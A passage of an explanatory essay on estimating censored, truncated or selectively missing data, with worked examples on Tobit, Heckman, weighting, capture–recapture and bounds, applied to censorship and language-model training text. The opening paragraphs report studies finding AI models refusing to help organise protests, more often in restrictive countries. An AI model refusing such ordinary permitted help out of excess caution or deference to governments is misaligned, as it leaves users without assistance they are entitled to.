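Safety training fits more of the evidence. Developers train models to avoid helping with dangerous activities, and a model may extend that caution to a protest where participants could face arrest. Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for freer countries. In the study by Liu and colleagues, American models refused to help with organising more often than with writing alone, by about 7 points if the activity supported the government and 22 points if it opposed it. Concern for the user's safety would produce roughly this pattern, but so would deference to the government.

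Neither study claims to have found the cause. The Board used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models instead of the chatbots that most people use. It switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so those filters cannot explain the refusals, but it could not see how the developers had trained the models. Liu and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between precaution under uncertain rules, a side effect of safety training, and the influence of training data. They also relied mainly on AI reviewers to code the answers, though these agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 480. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to questions about the Board's findings, and that Meta declined to comment.

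Developers could find out much of this by keeping copies of a model from each stage of training. If the copy from the end of pretraining continues an article about a protest in Riyadh as readily as one about a protest in London, but the finished model refuses to help only with the Riyadh article, then post-training caused the difference. Finding out whether the developer intended it would require internal records. The Board has asked AI companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output and how they respond.

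## How to estimate what is missing

An estimate of what the missing records contained depends on how they went missing, because the same surviving records can support opposite conclusions.

### The reporting rule is part of the evidence

Zack Davis's essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. A listener thinks the coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

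If the reporter planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. The odds are therefore 2³, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads. But if she reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds that the coin favours heads are then 2³ × (1/2)⁷, or 1 to 16, so it probably favours tails.

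The listener may not know which rule she follows. Suppose he thinks two rules are equally likely. Either she picked three flips at random before seeing the results, or she reported every head and no tails. The table shows how often each combination of rule and coin would produce this particular report, per million sets of ten flips.

| Reporting rule | Heads-biased coin | Tails-biased coin |
|---|---|---|
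| Three flips picked at random | 2,469 | 309 |
| Exactly the heads | 135 | 2,168 |

The two columns have nearly equal totals, so the odds that the coin favours heads are only 1.05 to 1. The listener has learned almost nothing about the coin from three genuine results.

A listener who is sure of the wrong rule for how the reporter picks flips is worse off than one who is unsure of the rule. A listener who wrongly believes that the reporter chose the flips in advance will be 89% confident that the coin favours heads, when the right figure is 6%. Davis adds that even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, which gives a dishonest reporter plenty of true examples. He concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because listeners can correct for a filter they know about.

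### Values beyond a known limit

A shop that sells out knows its own filter, because it knows how much stock it had. It can use this in a likelihood, which measures how probable the records are under a given description of demand. The shop then looks for the description that makes its records most probable. For censored values, the likelihood is

L = Π f(yᵢ) × Π [1 − F(aⱼ)]

The first product covers days with stock left over, when sales yᵢ equalled demand. Here f is the probability density of demand. The second product covers sell-out days, where 1 − F(aⱼ) is the probability that demand exceeded the stock aⱼ.

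The economist James Tobin published a version of this method, now known as the Tobit model, in *Econometrica* (1958). It assumes that the values follow a bell curve around a mean that may depend on other features. Reed College's *Limited Dependent Variables* explains it using car purchases. The amount a person would like to spend may rise smoothly with family size, but anyone who wants to spend less than the price of the cheapest car spends nothing.

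The limit can also hide low values. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) gives the example of an HIV test that cannot measure concentrations below 50 copies per millilitre. *Mind the Gap* (2023) applies the method to demand for electric-vehicle charging, and *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) combines it with a more flexible model of how demand varies.

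Suppose daily demand for umbrellas follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop always stocks 60. It sells out on half the days. Leaving those days out gives an average of 44, and treating sales as demand on every day gives 52. With enough records, the Tobit model gives the correct mean of 60.

That success depends on demand following a bell curve, because the records show only that demand exceeded 60 on sell-out days. In the earlier example, demand was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A Tobit model fitted to sales at a stock of 60 gives a mean of 50.4, which happens to be close to the true 50. But it would also give 50.4 if demand on every sell-out day were 61, which would make the true mean 42.4, or 100, which would make it 58.

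Chen and colleagues object that Tobit-type methods treat the limit as imposed from outside, even though a cloud provider's own forecasts determine its capacity. The likelihood is still valid if the forecasts use only recorded information, but it gives the provider no reason to add capacity to learn about demand.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which researchers often use for survival times, does not require a bell curve. It multiplies together the shares of people who survive each step:

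S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of people still in the study just before step i, and dᵢ is the number who die at that step. Suppose 100 patients enter a study and 20 die in the first year. Another 40 then move away, and 10 of the remaining 40 die in the second year. The estimated chance of surviving two years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Leaving out the patients who moved would give 50%, and counting them all as survivors would give 70%.

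The 60% figure is right if the patients who moved faced the same risk in the second year as those who stayed. If they moved to a hospice and all died that year, the true figure is 30%. The method cannot extend the curve past the longest follow-up or, in a shop, past the highest stock level.

### Letting surviving records stand for lost ones

If an analyst knows how likely each record was to survive, he can count rare survivors more heavily. This is inverse probability weighting:

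estimated average = Σ (yᵢ/sᵢ) / Σ (1/sᵢ)

The sums cover the surviving records, and sᵢ is the probability that record i survived. In the tax example, each critical post had a 20% chance of surviving, so each survivor counts as five. The 100 surviving critical posts count as 500, and the 500 favourable posts count once each. The estimated share of criticism is then 50%, which is correct. Sayer, the system that decides how long to wait for a server, uses the same kind of weight.

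The method works only if the probabilities are right and none is zero. If the analyst thinks that the censor deletes 70% of critical posts instead of 80%, his estimate of the share of critical posts is 40%. Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If only 1% of critical posts survived, about five would remain, each counting as 100. One more or one fewer would change the estimate by about 5 percentage points.

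### Choosing treatments when patients leave a trial

The same weights can correct what a system learns to do. *Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) considers cancer trials in which each patient receives one or more treatments in sequence. The goal is to learn a policy that chooses each treatment based on the patient's history, to maximise average survival during the trial. Some patients drop out, so their survival times are unknown.

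Their method starts with the last treatment and works backwards. At each stage t, it estimates the value Qₜ of each treatment, meaning how much longer a patient will live if he or she receives it now and the best available treatments later. It chooses the Qₜ that minimises the average of

[δₜ / S_C(uₜ)] × (Rₜ + max Qₜ₊₁ − Qₜ)²

Rₜ is the time the patient lived during this stage, and max Qₜ₊₁ is the estimated value of the best treatment at the next stage. The part in square brackets is the weight, and without it this is ordinary Q-learning. δₜ is 1 if the patient was still in the trial when the stage ended and 0 otherwise, uₜ is the time since the trial began, and S_C(u) is the probability that a patient does not drop out before time u. Goldberg and Kosorok estimate this probability with the Kaplan–Meier method, but treat dropping out as the event and death as censoring.

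To see why the weight matters, suppose patients on one treatment always live 10 months. On another, half live four months and half live 20, for an average of 12. Half of the patients still alive after a year leave the trial. Of 100 patients on the second treatment, the researchers see 50 die at four months but only 25 at 20 months. Without weights, the average is 9.3 months, and the first treatment looks better. Counting each of the 25 long survivors twice gives the correct average of 12 months.

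Goldberg and Kosorok tested the method on a simulated three-year trial of two treatments. The more aggressive treatment shrank tumours more but also weakened patients more. The simulation assigned treatments at random, so the data covered both. The learned policies produced longer average survival than any fixed sequence of treatments. They reached a little over 17 months, compared with 17.85 months for the best possible policy. The gap arose because the method used straight-line formulas for values that followed curves.

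Ignoring the dropouts made only a moderate difference when patients dropped out evenly over time. Deleting the dropouts' records caused substantial bias when about half of the patients dropped out and few long survival times remained.

The weighting method's main weakness is its assumption that dropping out is unrelated to a patient's condition or survival time. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) mentions patients who stop a treatment because they tolerate it poorly. If those patients would also have died sooner, the weights make the treatment look better than it is. Goldberg and Kosorok acknowledge that this assumption is hard to relax and that the method may be inefficient when many patients drop out.

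### Two chances to be right

An analyst can also predict the missing outcomes from the recorded features. Doubly robust estimation combines predictions with weights:

estimated average = average over all cases of [m(x) + (R/s(x)) × (y − m(x))]

Here m(x) is the predicted outcome for a case with features x, s(x) is the estimated probability that the outcome survived, and R is 1 if it survived and 0 otherwise. The second term uses the prediction errors on surviving cases to correct the predictions for all cases.

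In the earlier power cut, 20% of northern posts survived, and 80% of northern posts were critical. The table shows the estimate for the north when the analyst gets one or both of these figures wrong.

| Predicted criticism | Assumed survival rate | Estimated criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (wrong) | 20% (right) | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 40% (wrong) | 80% |
| 60% (wrong) | 40% (wrong) | 70% |

The estimate is correct if either figure is correct, as long as the recorded features explain which posts are missing. Region alone does not explain this when a censor deletes 80% of critical posts everywhere, because deletion then depends on whether a post is critical. An analyst who knows only each post's region can measure exactly what share of each region's posts survived and what share of those survivors are critical. The method will still estimate that 44.4% of posts are critical in the north and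 4.8% in the south, or 24.6% overall, when the true overall share is 50%.

### When unrecorded reasons affect selection

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) proposed a correction for cases where unrecorded factors affect both selection and the outcome. Its main example was women's wages, which researchers could observe only for women who worked. A woman may stay out of work because the wages available to her are low or because of circumstances at home.

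Heckman used one equation for the outcome and another for selection. If the unrecorded influences in both follow bell curves, then

average observed outcome = xβ + ρσλ

Here xβ is the average outcome for everyone with features x. ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on selection and the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the influences on the outcome. λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for people who are less likely to appear in the data. When few women with the same features work, those who do probably have unusual unrecorded reasons.

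The analyst first uses data on all the women, including those without jobs, to estimate each woman's probability of working. The analyst then calculates λ for each working woman and adds it to the wage regression as an extra feature.

Suppose employers would offer women with and without young children the same average wage, $20 an hour. Half of the mothers and 90% of the others work, so λ is about 0.8 for the mothers and 0.2 for the others. If ρσ is $5, working mothers earn $24 on average and other working women earn $21. Comparing only these averages would make it seem that having young children raises a woman's wage by $3. The regression attributes the $3 difference to the 0.6 difference in λ, which gives estimates of $5 for ρσ and $20 for the average offer in both groups.

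This works because having young children affects whether a woman works but, by assumption, not the wage employers would offer her. Without a feature that affects only selection, the estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the bell curve. A lender might use the loan officer who handled each application as that feature. If the lender assigns officers at random and some are stricter than others, the officer affects approval but not the applicant's ability to repay.

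The correction does not always change the answer. In a 1967 survey of American women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of important selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages.

Analysts need some information about the unobserved cases to estimate the probability of selection. Reed College's text contrasts a survey of all adults, which includes people who bought no car, with sales tax records, which contain only buyers. The tax records are truncated, so analysts cannot use them for Heckman's first step, which estimates that probability.

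### Learning from truncated samples

An analyst with truncated data can still use a likelihood if he knows the region S that records had to fall in:

L = Π f(yᵢ)/P(S)

Dividing by P(S), the probability that a record falls in the region, accounts for the records outside it. In 1897, Francis Galton studied the speeds of American trotting horses using a register that listed only those that had trotted a mile in two and a half minutes or less, with no count of the slower ones.

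*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* gave the first efficient method for data with many features. The method assumes that the full population is normal and starts with a guess at its mean and spread. It then draws artificial records from that guess, discards those outside S, the set of values that can be observed, and compares the rest with the real data. If the real records are higher on average, it raises its guess at the mean, and it keeps adjusting until the two sets match. S can have any shape, as long as the analyst can check whether a record falls inside it and it contains a reasonable share of the population. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of records needed grows with the number of features and the required accuracy just as it would for complete data.

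The same paper proves that no method can do this if the analyst knows nothing about S. A region made of many thin strips can make records from one bell curve look like records from another, even if the analyst has infinitely many records.

Later research therefore assumes that S is unknown but simple. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019) showed that a normal population can be recovered in that case, and that the number of records needed depends on how complicated the region's boundary may be. Liu, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation with optimal sample complexity*, study the simplest boundary, a single straight cut in an unknown place. If the cut removes at least 1% of the population, their method needs about as many records as learning from complete data would, again apart from logarithmic factors.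 It is also about as fast as computing an ordinary covariance matrix. They calculate that a direct version of the best earlier method takes at least d¹⁰ steps for d features, or 10²⁰ for 100 features.

The method relies on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the data is. A full bell curve has none, so any skewness must come from the cut, and its size indicates how severe the cut was. For example, suppose the umbrella shop with average demand of 60 has lost the records from its sell-out days. The remaining days have an average of 44, a standard deviation of 12 and a skewness of about −1, which is the skewness of half a bell curve. Half a bell curve has 0.6 times the standard deviation of the full curve, so the original standard deviation was 20. The cut lowered the average by 0.8 of that, or 16, so the original average was 60.

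If demand is instead spread evenly from 0 to 100, demand on the remaining days is spread evenly from 0 to 60. That distribution has no skewness, so someone using the method would conclude that nothing was missing and estimate average demand at 30, when the true average is 50.

*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to predicting an outcome from features. It cites a study of education and earnings whose data included only people earning less than a certain amount, and surveys of stars that miss several separate ranges of brightness. Its method is the first to handle an unknown set of such ranges in a reasonable time. The method learns which outcomes the data includes, then fits the relation between features and outcome. It requires the random variation in the outcome to follow a bell curve, but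 not the features.

Kouridakis and colleagues also require the surviving records to vary in every feature and combination of features, and they prove that this condition is unavoidable. Nobody can learn the effect of education, for example, from people who all had the same schooling. A minimum share of records must survive too, because the number of records required grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

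### When the chance of deletion has a maximum

The methods for truncated samples assume that a record's value determines whether it survives. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas instead consider an adversary who may delete each record with a probability that depends on its value but never exceeds ε. If ε is 50%, every kind of record has at least an even chance of surviving. If the population is normal with a known spread, an analyst with enough records can estimate its mean to any accuracy without knowing the deletion rule. The worst-case deletion described earlier, by contrast, leaves an error that more records cannot remove.

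This works because two bell curves with slightly different means differ by a large factor far from the centre. An adversary with a 50% limit can at most halve the number of records at any value, so they cannot hide a difference of more than a factor of two. If the possible means are 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the curves differ by more than a factor of two at values above about 1.6, where roughly one record in 20 lies. If the means are 0 and 0.1, this happens only above about 7, and only one or two values in a trillion are that large.

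The mean is therefore identified, but estimating it may require more records than anyone can collect. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give strong evidence that, when the data have many features, any reasonably fast method needs far more records than the theoretical minimum.

### Counting with two lists

When nobody knows how many records are missing, a second list can provide an estimate. Suppose one group records 200 protests and another records 150, with 60 on both lists. The second group found 60 of the 200 protests on the first list, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all protests, its 150 protests imply a total of 500. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in a second catch:

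estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The lists contain 290 different protests, so about 210 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 420 to 580.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a protest more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when the same censor affects both lists. Suppose there were really 1,000 protests, but the authorities completely hid half of them from both groups. The lists would still have 200 and 150 protests, with 60 on both, and the estimate would still be 500. Even if each group found the suppressed protests a tenth as often as the others, the estimate would rise only to about 600.

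Lists with different blind spots cause the opposite error. If one group mostly records protests in cities and the other mostly records rural ones, they will share few protests and the estimate will be too high. A third list can help detect such patterns, but cannot reveal protests that had no chance of appearing on any of the lists. Davis makes a related point about selective reporting, which is much harder to notice when all reporters share the same bias than when a single biased reporter stands out from the others.

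### Bounds

An analyst can calculate the full range of answers that fit the data instead of choosing one assumption about the missing values. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. The lower bound of the range uses the lowest possible value for every missing outcome, and the upper bound uses the highest.

For the shop that stocks 60 umbrellas, suppose demand is evenly spread between 0 and 100, and the owner knows only that it never exceeds 100. It has stock left on 60% of days, when demand averages 30. On the other 40%, demand is between 60 and 100. Average demand must therefore lie between

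0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42

and

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58

The range is 16 units wide because the share of sell-out days is 0.4 and demand on those days could vary by 40 units (0.4 × 40 = 16). More records at the same stock level won't narrow it. Stocking 80 units would narrow it to between 48 and 52, because fewer days would sell out and demand on each of them would be less uncertain. Without a known maximum demand, the data would give no upper bound.

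Wide bounds can still be enough to make a decision. The owner can tell from her records that average demand exceeds 40, but not whether it exceeds 55.

An extra assumption can shrink the range, sometimes to a single number. Sales below 60 are spread evenly, with 1% of days for each additional umbrella. Suppose the owner assumes that higher demand is never more common than lower demand. Then no level above 60 can account for more than 1% of days, and the 40% of days that sold out must be spread evenly up to 100. Average demand is exactly 50. The average is now identified, but the shop can check the assumption only up to a demand of 60.

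### Estimates for language-model training text

Researchers have tried these estimators mainly on medical, economic and simulated data. The main studies of language-model training text, such as the audit of C4 and the search for official Chinese articles, counted or compared documents but did not use Tobit, Heckman's correction, capture–recapture or bounds to estimate what had disappeared before the crawl.

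Developers repeat text from some sources during training, which resembles weighting. But they usually choose how often to repeat it by testing what improves the model, not by estimating how much similar text was lost.

Capture–recapture would be easy to try on two independent archives of suppressed Chinese articles. The estimate would leave out anything that censors blocked before publication. Researchers with early copies of social media posts could instead estimate how often censors deleted each kind of post, and give more weight to surviving posts of the kinds deleted most often.

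Weighting text has a drawback that weighting numbers does not. Counting each critical post about the tax as five corrects the estimated share of criticism, but a model weighted this way is trained on the same 100 posts five times, so it cannot learn an argument that appeared only in the 400 deleted posts.

### When nothing of a kind survives

C4's blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A developer with only the filtered corpus and these two rates could restore the original balance between the dialects by giving each surviving document in African American English a weight of 1.72 and each White-aligned one a weight of 1.07. But the blocklist removed every document that contained a listed word, so the reweighted corpus would still contain none of them.

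This limit is general because p(x, y)s(x, y) in the selection formula is zero whenever s(x, y) is zero, whatever p(x, y) is. The data therefore looks the same whether such records were originally rare or common. If the censor had deleted all 500 critical posts, the surviving posts would be consistent with any original share of critical posts from zero to just below 100%.

The analyst then has to rely on an assumption or on data from elsewhere. The assumption might be that demand follows the same bell curve above the shop's stock level, or that opinion in a silenced region matches opinion in its neighbours. The outside data might come from a lender's loans to some applicants it would normally reject, a developer's unfiltered copy of its corpus, or interviews with a random sample of citizens. The interviews would give the share of critics but would not recover what they had written.
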